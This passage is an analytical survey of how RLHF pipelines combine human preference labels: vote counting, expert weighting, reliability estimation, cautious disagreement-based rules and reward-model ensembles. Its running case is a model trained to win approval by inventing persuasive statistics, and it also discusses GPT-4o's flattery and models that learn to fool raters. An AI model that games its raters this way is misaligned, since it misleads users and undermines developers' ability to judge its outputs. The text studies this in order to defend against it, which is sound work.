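*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset built by more than 13,500 volunteers. Several people ranked the replies to each message, with three rankings required under the published settings. The team combined these rankings using ranked pairs, an election method that accepts the most one-sided majority results first and skips any later result that would complete a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. With only two replies, this is the same as a majority vote. The final ranking does not show whether a reply won by three votes to none or two to one, so a narrow win for an exploit counts as much as a unanimous win for a better answer. A small number of very active volunteers also contributed much of the dataset, so one person's weakness could influence many rankings.

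### Training on votes and on individual labels

Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority labels and others on every annotator's label, then tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The table gives the average win rate that each model predicted for the response it rated higher.

| Test pairs | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, clear majority and no opposing votes | 79% | 67% |
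| MultiPref, most annotators called a tie | 66% | 58% |
| HelpSteer2, clear majority and no opposing votes | 75% | 72% |
| HelpSteer2, most annotators called a tie | 67% | 63% |

Reward models trained on majority labels had stronger preferences, as expected from the panel arithmetic. On the first kind of MultiPref pair, the predicted win rates correspond to score differences of about 1.32 with majority labels and 0.71 without, a ratio of 1.9. That is similar to the calculated effect of a five-person panel, though MultiPref had four raters per pair and converting average win rates into scores is approximate. The model trained on majority labels also had the stronger preference on pairs that most annotators called a tie, which are the closest to the case of a few fooled raters among many neutral ones.

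Models trained on majority labels and models trained on individual labels were about equally accurate at predicting individual annotators' choices. Their accuracies on MultiPref were 66.3% and 64.8%, and the difference on HelpSteer2 was smaller. A developer who compared only accuracy would therefore miss the change in the size of the rewards. Zhang and colleagues also found that even models trained on all the labels predicted about as large a reward difference on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, so real reward models recover win rates less accurately than the formulas assume.

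In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, with about three people rating each response. They combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and fine-tuned seven language models on each version.

| Labels used | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
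| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

On this measure, majority voting did hardly better than using a single rater, and averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information about safety. That is plausible, because a vote can discard the ratings of a minority who object to something offensive as easily as it discards the ratings of people who have been fooled.

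The amount of data could also explain much of the pattern. The version with all ratings had about three labels per response, and raters fully agreed on only about 15% of responses. Three raters choosing from five scores will often have no majority, which may have weakened the majority version too. The experiment did not include a known exploit, so it does not show which method best resists one.

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) selected four equal sets of 2,000 comparisons from the OpenAI summary data and trained a reward model on each. The model trained on a mixture of high and low agreement was the most accurate, ahead of the one trained on the highest agreement. This is a reason to keep some pairs on which raters disagree.

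But the high-agreement model was better at recognising summaries faithful to their source, the quality an invented statistic would damage. Its scores correlated at 0.75 with experts' ratings of factual consistency, compared with 0.35 for the mixed model. Raters may agree most readily when one summary contains an obvious error. However, a model trained on a random selection of comparisons reached 0.69, and each figure comes from a single reward model, so the benefit of choosing high-agreement pairs could be small.

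### When each item has only one label

Majority voting is impossible when an item has only one label, as with most InstructGPT comparisons, Chatbot Arena votes and thumbs ratings in an ordinary chatbot. The summarization team also usually collected one label per comparison so it could cover more comparisons, even though three labels would have been more reliable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a second labeler would often have chosen differently.

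Liu and colleagues describe the usual assumption that each label in such data is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. Under that assumption, the gains worked out earlier for individual raters apply. Adding a second rater to every pair would not help, because the vote ties when the two raters disagree.

A developer could hire panels to judge users' conversations again, but panel members would have to guess what the user wanted, and many conversations are private. Having several people judge only some of the items is cheaper than hiring a panel for every item. In the summarization project, 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which let the team measure agreement. The team also tried leaving out labelers who agreed less with others, but this did not make the reward model more accurate.

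Panels drawn from the same workforce can also mislead a developer who tests the finished model with them, much as users' approval misled OpenAI about GPT-4o. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels trained it.

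## Does giving experts more weight remove the gain?

Majority voting and simple averaging both count a careful rater and a gullible one equally. A developer who can tell them apart can give the careful rater's labels more weight. This helps only if the extra weight goes to people who resist the particular exploit, and the usual ways of finding good raters don't test for that.

### From share of people to share of weight

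Suppose each susceptible rater counts w times as much as any other rater. Susceptible raters then hold

εw / (εw + 1 − ε)

of the total weight, and this share replaces ε in the earlier formulas for averages. With ε at 0.1 and w at a quarter, it is 0.025/0.925, or 2.7%. An exploit that adds 3 points to those raters' scores now raises the weighted mean by 0.08 instead of 0.30.

The table also covers choices between two answers, with all the other raters neutral. The last column is for a model that invents a statistic in 1% of its answers before training and is trained with τ = 0.05.

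| Weight of each susceptible rater | Their share of the weight | Gain in mean score | Bradley–Terry gain | Share of answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 94% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 36% |
| 1/2 | 5.3% | 0.16 | 0.11 | 7.7% |
| 1/4 | 2.7% | 0.08 | 0.05 | 2.9% |
| 1/10 | 1.1% | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.5% |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.0% |

Giving experts more weight removes the gain only if susceptible raters are left with no weight. But training magnifies gains exponentially, so cutting susceptible raters' weight to a quarter prevents most of the damage.

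In practice, weights would differ among susceptible raters. The gain then depends on how their average weight compares with the average for all raters. If weights are unrelated to susceptibility, the two averages are the same and the gain stays at 0.30, however unequal the weights are. If susceptible raters receive more weight on average than others, the gain grows, as in the first row.

### The best weights for independent raters

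*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) shows how much more a better rater should count in a vote between two options. The best weight for a rater who is right with probability a is ln(a / (1 − a)), the same log-odds measure as in Lu and colleagues' model of trust in AI.

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so five of them together get 2.03 and cannot outvote the better rater. If the better rater picks A and the other five pick B, the odds that A is correct are 9 × (2/3)⁵, or about 1.2 to 1. A rater who guesses at random gets zero weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote counts for the other side.

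The rule assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, call its only "truly restrictive" assumption. It also assumes that each rater has a single accuracy, which matters just as much for exploits. A rater who is right on 80% of ordinary pairs gets a weight of 1.39 on every pair, even pairs with an invented statistic, where they may always be wrong.

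Developers also have to estimate each rater's accuracy, and small samples make the formula unstable. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of answering ten test questions perfectly, and the formula gives a perfect record infinite weight. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious rule that sets the weight to the estimated accuracy minus one half. It works even with very few past answers, but it cannot make full use of one outstanding expert. In the example above, the 90% rater would get a weight of 0.4 and the other five a combined weight of 0.5, so the five would now win.

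### Estimating reliability without known answers

The standard way to estimate accuracy from the labels alone comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of people compiling a patient's record when nobody knows the true answers. Applied to preference labels, the method has four steps:

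1. Guess the correct verdict on each pair, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each rater by how often they match those guesses.
3. Guess the verdicts again, giving more weight to raters with better scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Real implementations use probabilities instead of firm guesses. Huang and colleagues, whose MultiPref reliability scores appeared earlier, also allow for each rater's habits, such as calling too many ties. Each round fits the labels at least as well as the last, but the process can settle on an answer that isn't the best.

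The method works well when most raters are right about most pairs and their mistakes are unrelated. To see what happens with an exploit, suppose 100 raters judge the same 1,000 pairs of answers. In 50 of the pairs, the answers are identical except that one contains an invented statistic. Ten raters always choose the answer with the statistic, and the other 90 choose at random. On the 950 ordinary pairs, those 90 raters are right 75% of the time.

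The first majority vote is almost always right about the ordinary pairs, but it favors the statistic on about 85% of the other 50. The next table shows the scores and log-odds weights that the ten susceptible raters would have after that vote.

| The ten susceptible raters | Their estimated accuracy | Others' estimated accuracy | Weight relative to others | Their share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
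| Right on 55% of ordinary pairs | 57% | 74% | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| Right on 75% of ordinary pairs | 76% | 74% | 1.08 | 11% |
| Scored only on pairs with the statistic | 85% | 52% | 18 | 67% |

The method works if the susceptible raters are also careless elsewhere, because it then cuts their weight to a quarter of everyone else's. The same cut lowered the gain from 0.30 to 0.08.

If the ten susceptible raters judge ordinary pairs as well as anyone, a developer who estimated reliability on those pairs alone would leave their weight unchanged. Including the 50 pairs with the statistic makes things slightly worse, because the susceptible raters then look more accurate than the rest even though they are less accurate. The ten agree with each other on all 50, which pulls the majority their way, while the raters who choose at random match the majority only about half the time.

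The last row shows the worst case, in which the method sees only pairs that contain the exploit. The ten susceptible raters then look like experts, and the others look like guessers. After one reweighting, the ten hold two-thirds of the weight and decide every vote. In the next round, the method scores them as perfect and gives the coin-flippers no weight. Smaller panels also shift weight toward susceptible raters. On pairs with the statistic, a susceptible rater on a panel of five would match the majority 76% of the time, compared with 68% for a coin-flipper.

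A developer could end up close to that last row for good reasons. Liu and colleagues describe models that estimate each rater's reliability separately for each type of prompt, which is sensible because raters know more about some topics than others. But if an exploit appears mostly in one type of prompt, such as questions about business research, the estimates for that type may give extra weight to the raters who fall for it.

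A common alternative gives each rater a reliability parameter β. Liu and colleagues write the probability that the rater prefers response A to response B as

σ(β(r_A − r_B)).

A rater with a β of zero chooses at random, and one with a high β nearly always picks the response with the higher score. No value of β describes someone who judges ordinary answers well but always prefers one with an invented statistic. If the reward model has already learned to score answers with statistics higher, this rater's choices will closely match its scores, and the rater may get a higher β. Some methods also use β to decide whom to ask next, which could bring in more labels from raters with this weakness.

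### When most raters fall for it

When an exploit convinces most raters, those who resist it look unreliable, as they would with any mistake that most raters share. This case is realistic, since Wen and colleagues' readers accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers. Suppose 70 of the 100 raters choose the statistic, the other 30 see through it, and everyone is right on 75% of ordinary pairs. The majority now backs the statistic on all 50 pairs, so the 30 who were right get an estimated accuracy of 71% and the 70 who were wrong get 76%. The 30 raters' share of the total weight falls from 30% to 25%.

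If the 30 are much better raters in general, their accuracy on ordinary pairs can make up for this. But they would have to be right on about 99% of ordinary pairs to overturn the verdicts on the statistic.

Research on crowdsourcing has studied a similar problem, in which workers deliberately agree on wrong labels. According to *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021), carefully chosen false answers can substantially increase the errors of methods that weight workers by estimated reliability. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) reports more encouraging results. Its experiments added simulated workers who all submitted the same label, until they supplied half the labels. A method designed to correct for some workers answering far more tasks than others withstood this better than majority voting. But the simulated workers were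 easier to detect because they answered every task. Raters who sincerely like invented statistics may not be unusually active, so they could be harder to detect.

### Weighting in preference training

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues built the Dawid–Skene procedure into a training method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). RGPO first estimates each rater's reliability and the most probable verdict on each pair, and drops the pairs it classes as ties. It then gives more weight in training to pairs where reliable raters agree. In the standard setting, a unanimous pair counts about 1.8 times as much as an evenly split one.

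The team tested RGPO on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with two small language models and three training methods, including Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows the results for DPO with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref. Both benchmarks in the table measure how often a language model judge picks the trained model's answers over those of a version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

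| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| All raters weighted equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Equal weights, least confident labels removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO without the reliability estimates | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO without the extra weight for agreement | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the reliability estimates. Other results were mostly positive but less consistent. With another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RGPO lowered DPO's Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%.

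These experiments tested RGPO on the disagreement already present in the two datasets, not on errors that a model had learned to induce. Some responses may contain persuasive tricks, but the team did not identify any or measure whether RGPO reduced the reward for them. The benchmarks could not show whether it did, because a trick that impresses the judge would count as an improvement.

The way RGPO handles ties could weaken an exploit in some cases and strengthen it in others. On MultiPref, RGPO classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting. Dropping these ties would remove many pairs on which one rater likes the statistic and the others see no difference. But RGPO ignores tie votes when it measures agreement. If two of four raters choose the statistic, the other two call a tie, and RGPO settles on the statistic, the pair gets the same weight as a unanimous one.

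Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusts for individual raters in a different way. Some people use the whole of a 100-point scale while others rarely leave the 60s, and some are stricter than others. For each rater, PEBS converts the reward model's output into a predicted score:

predicted score = slope × reward + offset.

The slope measures how strongly the rater's scores respond to the reward, and the offset measures how generous the rater is. Estimates based on few ratings would be unreliable, so PEBS moves them towards the average for all raters. This reduced the typical error in predicting a rater's scores by 8.6% on PRISM, from 25.5 points to 23.3, and by 9.7% on PluriHarms.

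More accurate predictions do not remove an exploit. Raj proves that PEBS never changes which of two responses has the higher predicted score, as long as every rater's slope is positive. One of 1,394 PRISM raters had a slightly negative slope, and the method picked the preferred response 68.3% of the time with or without the adjustment. If the reward model has learned to overrate invented statistics, PEBS will overrate them for every rater with a positive slope, a little for some and a lot for others.

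Raj tested PEBS against reversed ratings and simulated hostile users, and its predictions were more accurate than a baseline's at every level tested. In a separate reinforcement learning test, the uncorrected reward collapsed as the model drifted from its starting point, but the corrected one did not. This second test comes closer to testing an exploit than any of the RGPO experiments, but no human raters judged the trained model's answers, so it could not show whether the model had learned to fool them.

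### Choosing experts by test or by credentials

A developer can measure raters' reliability with test questions that have known answers, instead of inferring it. The test has to include examples of the exploit. Otherwise it has the same weakness as the ordinary pairs above, because raters who fall for invented statistics may do well on everything else.

Suppose 10% of candidates are susceptible to invented statistics, 20% object to them and 70% are neutral and choose at random. Each candidate judges ten pairs of answers that differ only by an invented statistic, and passes by choosing the plain answer at least eight times. All the objectors pass, none of the susceptible candidates do, and about 5% of the neutral candidates pass by luck. Those who pass choose the answer with the statistic only 8% of the time, compared with 45% for all candidates.

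This is a strong filter, but it rejects three-quarters of the candidates. Someone who dislikes all statistics would also pass, so the test needs pairs in which a real statistic makes the answer better. The test also covers only exploits the developer has already thought of. People who check a suspicious number may check other things too, but this would need testing.

Test questions can also teach raters. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received feedback learned to adjust how much they trusted an AI assistant. Participants earned nothing extra for accuracy. The researchers measured beliefs only immediately after each conversation, so it's unclear how long the effect lasts.

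Choosing raters by their credentials is simpler, but a degree is only indirect evidence that someone will notice a particular trick. The two experts who rated each MultiPref pair disagreed about half the time. To justify giving experts more weight, a developer would want evidence that they are less likely to be fooled by persuasive mistakes.

### Do experts resist persuasive wrong answers?

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested how 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians used an AI system to diagnose skin conditions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the results, which appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026. When a language model explained the AI's diagnosis, lay people's accuracy rose by about 13% when the diagnosis was right and fell by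 about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the explanation of a wrong diagnosis was convincing.

Lay people distinguished melanomas from harmless moles, while physicians chose among several skin diseases, so the results don't isolate the effect of expertise. The 320 medical students who did the physicians' task are a better comparison. They deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians did, which suggests that practical experience helps in addition to formal knowledge.

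MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. If raters respond the same way, training on their approval could reward vagueness.

The physicians were more vulnerable when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own opinion. This is a serious limitation for preference labels, because raters normally read the responses first. A developer could ask experts to sketch their own answer before they see the model's, though this would take more of their time.

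Other studies have found that wrong advice does mislead doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which physicians in Pakistan diagnosed fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose AI suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones, so knowing about AI's weaknesses was not enough to protect them.

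An older mammogram experiment shows how much experience can matter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were always correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a correct suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
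|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points among the least experienced radiologists and by 37 among the most experienced. If experience reduced susceptibility to an exploit by the same proportion, the share of susceptible raters would fall from 10% to about 6%, and the gain would fall from 0.20 to 0.12. Even with this smaller gain, training could make the exploit considerably more common.

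How easily an expert can check an answer probably matters too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. An economist may know at once that a claimed survey is implausible but still need half an hour to confirm that it doesn't exist.

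*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved diagnoses by less experienced physicians but not by specialists. Biased outputs markedly reduced the benefit. Specialists may have relied less on the suggestions or had less room to improve, so this is only weak evidence that they resist the model's mistakes.

All these studies concern people taking advice. In most of them, the mistakes were inserted deliberately or were ordinary AI errors, and none came from a model trained to win those experts' approval. Such a model could be harder to resist. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* notes that AI systems might be more persuasive when their errors are inadvertent than when they are defending an assigned falsehood. Wen and colleagues' programming students had relevant skills and still accepted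 more faulty programs after the model was trained.

### What experts add and what they miss

Experts are most useful when they turn neutral labels into objections. Discounting susceptible raters can at best reduce the gain to zero, but enough objections make it negative. Suppose that 10% of ordinary raters are susceptible and the rest are neutral, so the statistic wins 55% of their choices. If a share x of all labels comes from experts who always object, the win rate is

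0.55 × (1 − x).

The share of labels favoring the statistic falls below one half once experts supply more than 9% of the labels, even if their labels count no more than anyone else's. If the experts miss the problem often enough to choose the statistic 30% of the time, they must supply more than 20% of the labels to bring the share below one half. Counting each expert's label three times lowers that threshold to about 8%.

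Experts who neither fall for the statistic nor notice it are much less useful, because they only dilute the susceptible raters' share of the weight, as any neutral rater would. A cardiologist's credentials may be irrelevant to a claim about working from home. Expert weighting therefore needs experts in the right field for each prompt, and everyday requests often do not belong to a clear field.

Giving experts more weight also costs more. If an expert label costs five times as much as an ordinary one, a budget for 1,000 ordinary labels buys about 667 ordinary labels and 67 expert ones. If the experts always object to the exploit, that is just enough to cancel its gain, but the developer gets 27% fewer labels overall. The money is well spent if experts catch many different exploits, but less so if they catch only one.

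The greatest risk of giving experts more weight is that the mistakes they share also get more weight. Experts in a field may have similar training, read the same journals and trust the same kinds of evidence, so they may miss the same things. OpenAI's expert testers, for example, did not clearly identify the flattery in the GPT-4o update.

Suppose ten of 100 raters are experts and each counts nine times as much as an ordinary rater, so experts hold half the total weight. A tactic that fools one expert and leaves everyone else neutral then has a susceptible share of 5%, compared with 1% under equal weighting. With the same starting rate and τ as before, training raises the tactic's frequency to 7% of answers instead of 1.5%. This could favor impressive but irrelevant technical citations, which most ordinary raters would ignore.

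## Can a rule that watches disagreement do better?

Averages, majority votes and expert weights all estimate the centre of raters' opinions. An exploit that fools one rater in ten also widens the spread, because a few raters score the answer much higher than everyone else. A developer can lower the reward for answers that split raters in this way. This can remove the exploit's gain completely, but it also penalises answers that help only a few people.

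### Four cautious rules

Suppose all raters would give the plain answer the same score, and adding the invented statistic raises that score by 3 points for 10% of them, so the mean rises by 0.3.

A variance penalty subtracts λ times the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. The statistic raises the variance from zero to 0.1 × 0.9 × 3² = 0.81, so its gain is

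0.3 − 0.81λ,

which is negative once λ exceeds 0.37.

A low-quantile rule rewards an answer according to its harshest raters. The 0.01 quantile is the score that only 1% of raters score it below. An exploit that 10% of raters love and 90% ignore leaves that quantile unchanged, so it adds no reward.

A worst-off-group rule averages the scores within each group of raters and uses the lowest average. A cross-group rule requires approval from groups that usually disagree. How well either rule works depends on how the developer divides raters into groups.

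The table compares the statistic with a useful example, which raises the score by 1 point for 95% of raters and lowers it by 1 point for the other 5%.

| Rule | Gain from the statistic | Gain from the useful example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.30 | +0.90 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.11 | +0.81 |
| 0.01 quantile | 0 | −1.00 |
| Worst-off group, if each group shares one opinion | 0 | −1.00 |
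| Worst-off group, if every group has the same mix | +0.30 | +0.90 |

The low quantile stops the exploit but also rejects an improvement that 95% of raters like. It lets slightly more than one rater in a hundred veto a change, so a few saboteurs could easily block one.

The variance penalty does well on both, but it is weak against mild exploits. With λ at one half, a tactic that adds 3 points for a tenth of raters lowers the penalised score by 0.11, while one that adds 1 point for the same raters raises it by 0.06, so training would favour the milder tactic.

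Real scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the exploit. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, the statistic raises the 0.01 quantile by 0.06, because some of the harshest raters are susceptible too. A penalty on the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, can also leave the exploit rewarded. The statistic raises the standard deviation only from 1.5 to 1.75, so the mean minus one standard deviation still rises by 0.05.

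### Who counts as a group?

If a developer groups raters by age or country and 10% of each group is susceptible, every group's average rises by 0.3, and the worst-off-group rule offers no protection. If 20% of the least satisfied group is susceptible, its average rises by 0.6, so the tactic gains twice as much under the rule.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the worst-off-group rule to language models. In one experiment, the trained model wrote text that was both positive and concise, which satisfied both the majority's preference and the minority's. The two groups differed in taste, and neither was mistaken.

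Finding the groups is difficult even in simple cases. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. Their software sorted the raters' choices into three clusters, which matched the true groups with a score of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training a separate reward model for each cluster narrowed the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But the single pooled model predicted only 46.9% of choices, which is worse than chance, so almost any alternative would have seemed like an improvement. Raters who fall for invented statistics would probably be harder to find than raters who want short answers.

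### Community Notes

Community Notes, the crowd-sourced fact-checking system on X, is the best-known rule that requires approval across groups. Contributors write notes to appear beneath posts, and other contributors rate whether the notes are helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the system's original name, describes an algorithm that predicts each rating as

overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

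The algorithm learns all these quantities from the ratings. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the viewpoints are whatever characteristic best explains why raters vote differently, and that nobody defines them in advance as liberal or conservative. Approval from both sides raises a note's helpfulness, while approval from one side mostly gives it a slant. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), X shows a note only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its slant is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets some further conditions.

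This rule would stop the invented statistic only in fairly special cases. If raters form two equal camps at opposite ends of the viewpoint scale, a note's helpfulness is roughly the midpoint between the camps' average ratings. When a tenth of each camp is susceptible, approval rises equally in both camps, and the whole increase counts as helpfulness. When the susceptible raters all belong to one camp, the midpoint still rises by as much as a plain average would, and the limit on slant excludes only very lopsided cases. Using the lower of the two camps' averages would remove the gain when the susceptible raters are all in one camp, but not when they are spread equally across both.

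X's version uses a single viewpoint scale, which *Two Fault Lines* (2026) says is meant "to avoid overfitting". If politics explains most of the variation in votes, that scale would probably miss a split between gullible and careful raters.

A cautious rule also needs many labels per item. In a sample of 529,847 notes in *Needs More Ratings*, 34% had ratings good enough to pass but not yet enough of them. Most preference datasets have one to five labels per item, so a similar rule would leave nearly every item undecided.

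Hostile raters are another problem. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) runs simulations that include a minority who deliberately rate helpful notes down, and concludes that the system is vulnerable to such manipulation. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists some of X's extra defences, such as detecting cliques that rate the same notes and waiting for more ratings before a note's status becomes final.

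### Predicting a distribution instead of a score

When each item has one label, a developer cannot measure the spread of opinion directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning to estimate it. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that response A beats response B is

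Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The other version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores. Both versions learn by making the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

If the answer with the statistic beats the plain one 55% of the time, every rater may lean slightly towards it or a tenth may always choose it, and that comparison alone can't show which. Comparisons with other answers can help distinguish the two cases. Suppose a strong answer beats the plain one 95% of the time. If a tenth of raters always choose the statistic and the rest ignore it, the answer with the statistic beats the strong answer 14.5% of the time. If every rater instead liked it slightly more, by the 0.20 in Bradley–Terry score that gives a 55% win rate, it would beat the strong answer only about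 6% of the time. A distributional model can account for the extra wins by predicting a wider range of scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Raters had picked the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, and the reward model had no information about which goal applied. The team counted how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They also measured how often each model's scores matched raters' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

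| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both kinds of label | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, scored by its mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, scored by its 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by its mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
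| Categorical, scored by its 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring by the 0.01 quantile cut the categorical model's preference for harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing its helpfulness accuracy. The fairer comparison is with the standard model trained on the same labels, which preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. The cautious rule roughly halved that rate, but its accuracy was two percentage points lower.

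The method also detected that the data mixed two goals. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores the responses themselves explained. For the bell-curve version, the figure was 89% with helpfulness labels, 77% with harmlessness labels and only 53% with both.

But the hidden disagreement here was between labelling goals, not between gullible and careful people. Half the labels reflected each goal, and the two goals conflict on jailbreak prompts. If only a tenth of raters liked invented statistics, their disagreement with the rest would be much harder to detect. The team also tested only the reward models' preferences and did not train a chatbot on them.

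The result also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. With scores that already vary by 1.5 points, the true 0.01 quantile rises by 0.06 when the statistic fools a tenth of raters. The 0.01 quantile of a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation falls by 0.28, because a bell curve's two tails must lengthen together. That error happens to help against exploits, but it would equally penalise an honest answer that some raters love and nobody dislikes.

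### Do reward models notice real disagreement?

Ordinary reward models' scores barely reflect disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained one such model on HelpSteer2's combined scores. The scores it gave to paired responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators clearly agreed, and by 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses. A language model acting as judge did no better, picking a winner in 74% of disputed MultiPref pairs and 73% of agreed ones.

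Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models could tell disputed pairs from agreed ones. They measured how often a model ranked a random disputed pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair, so guessing would give 0.5. Models that output a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49. The original bell-curve method of Siththaranjan and colleagues got 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but it predicted annotators' choices less accurately than the ordinary models.

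The team's own versions did somewhat better, scoring 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, they trained a bell-curve model on ties and on whether a preference was slight or strong, which the original method ignores. On HelpSteer2, they trained a model to predict how many annotators would give each score from 1 to 5.

A detector with a score of 0.65 would miss many disputed pairs and flag many agreed ones. Even a perfect detector would mostly find differences of taste. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref disagreements the team examined and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Penalising disagreement in data like this would probably make a chatbot's style blander long before it stopped it from inventing statistics.

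### Ensembles of reward models

The closest controlled comparison between averages and cautious rules uses several reward models, called an ensemble, in place of several raters. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had a large reward model label pairs of responses as a stand-in for true human opinion, then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five small reward models on these labels and compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

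The main test selected the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With the noisy labels, selecting by the mean eventually led to responses that the large model scored lower, while the two cautious rules showed no such decline. In reinforcement learning, a small drift penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent the decline with the cautious rules, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered quality.

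Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with labels from real people. Taking the mean of the reward models' scores was usually the best method or close to it, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Ensembles still helped. On summaries of Reddit posts, choosing the best of many samples with a single reward model beat the starting model 85.3% of the time, compared with 90% using the mean score of five reward models trained separately from scratch.

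However, no rule helped when all five models made the same mistake. Trained on helpfulness labels, the chatbot began writing roughly half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the training data were lists. On the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. The five reward models all scored these habits highly, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

The two studies' results are consistent. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which resembles raters clicking without reading, and their five models differed only in their random starting points and the order in which they saw the data. The models' errors were therefore largely independent, so a cautious rule could catch them. But when an exploit fools a tenth of raters, every model trained on the pooled labels learns the same bonus of 0.20 for it. An ensemble could reveal the split among raters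 only if each model learned from different raters and the susceptible raters were concentrated in some of the groups.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula,

reward = −c × ln(average of e^(−score/c)),

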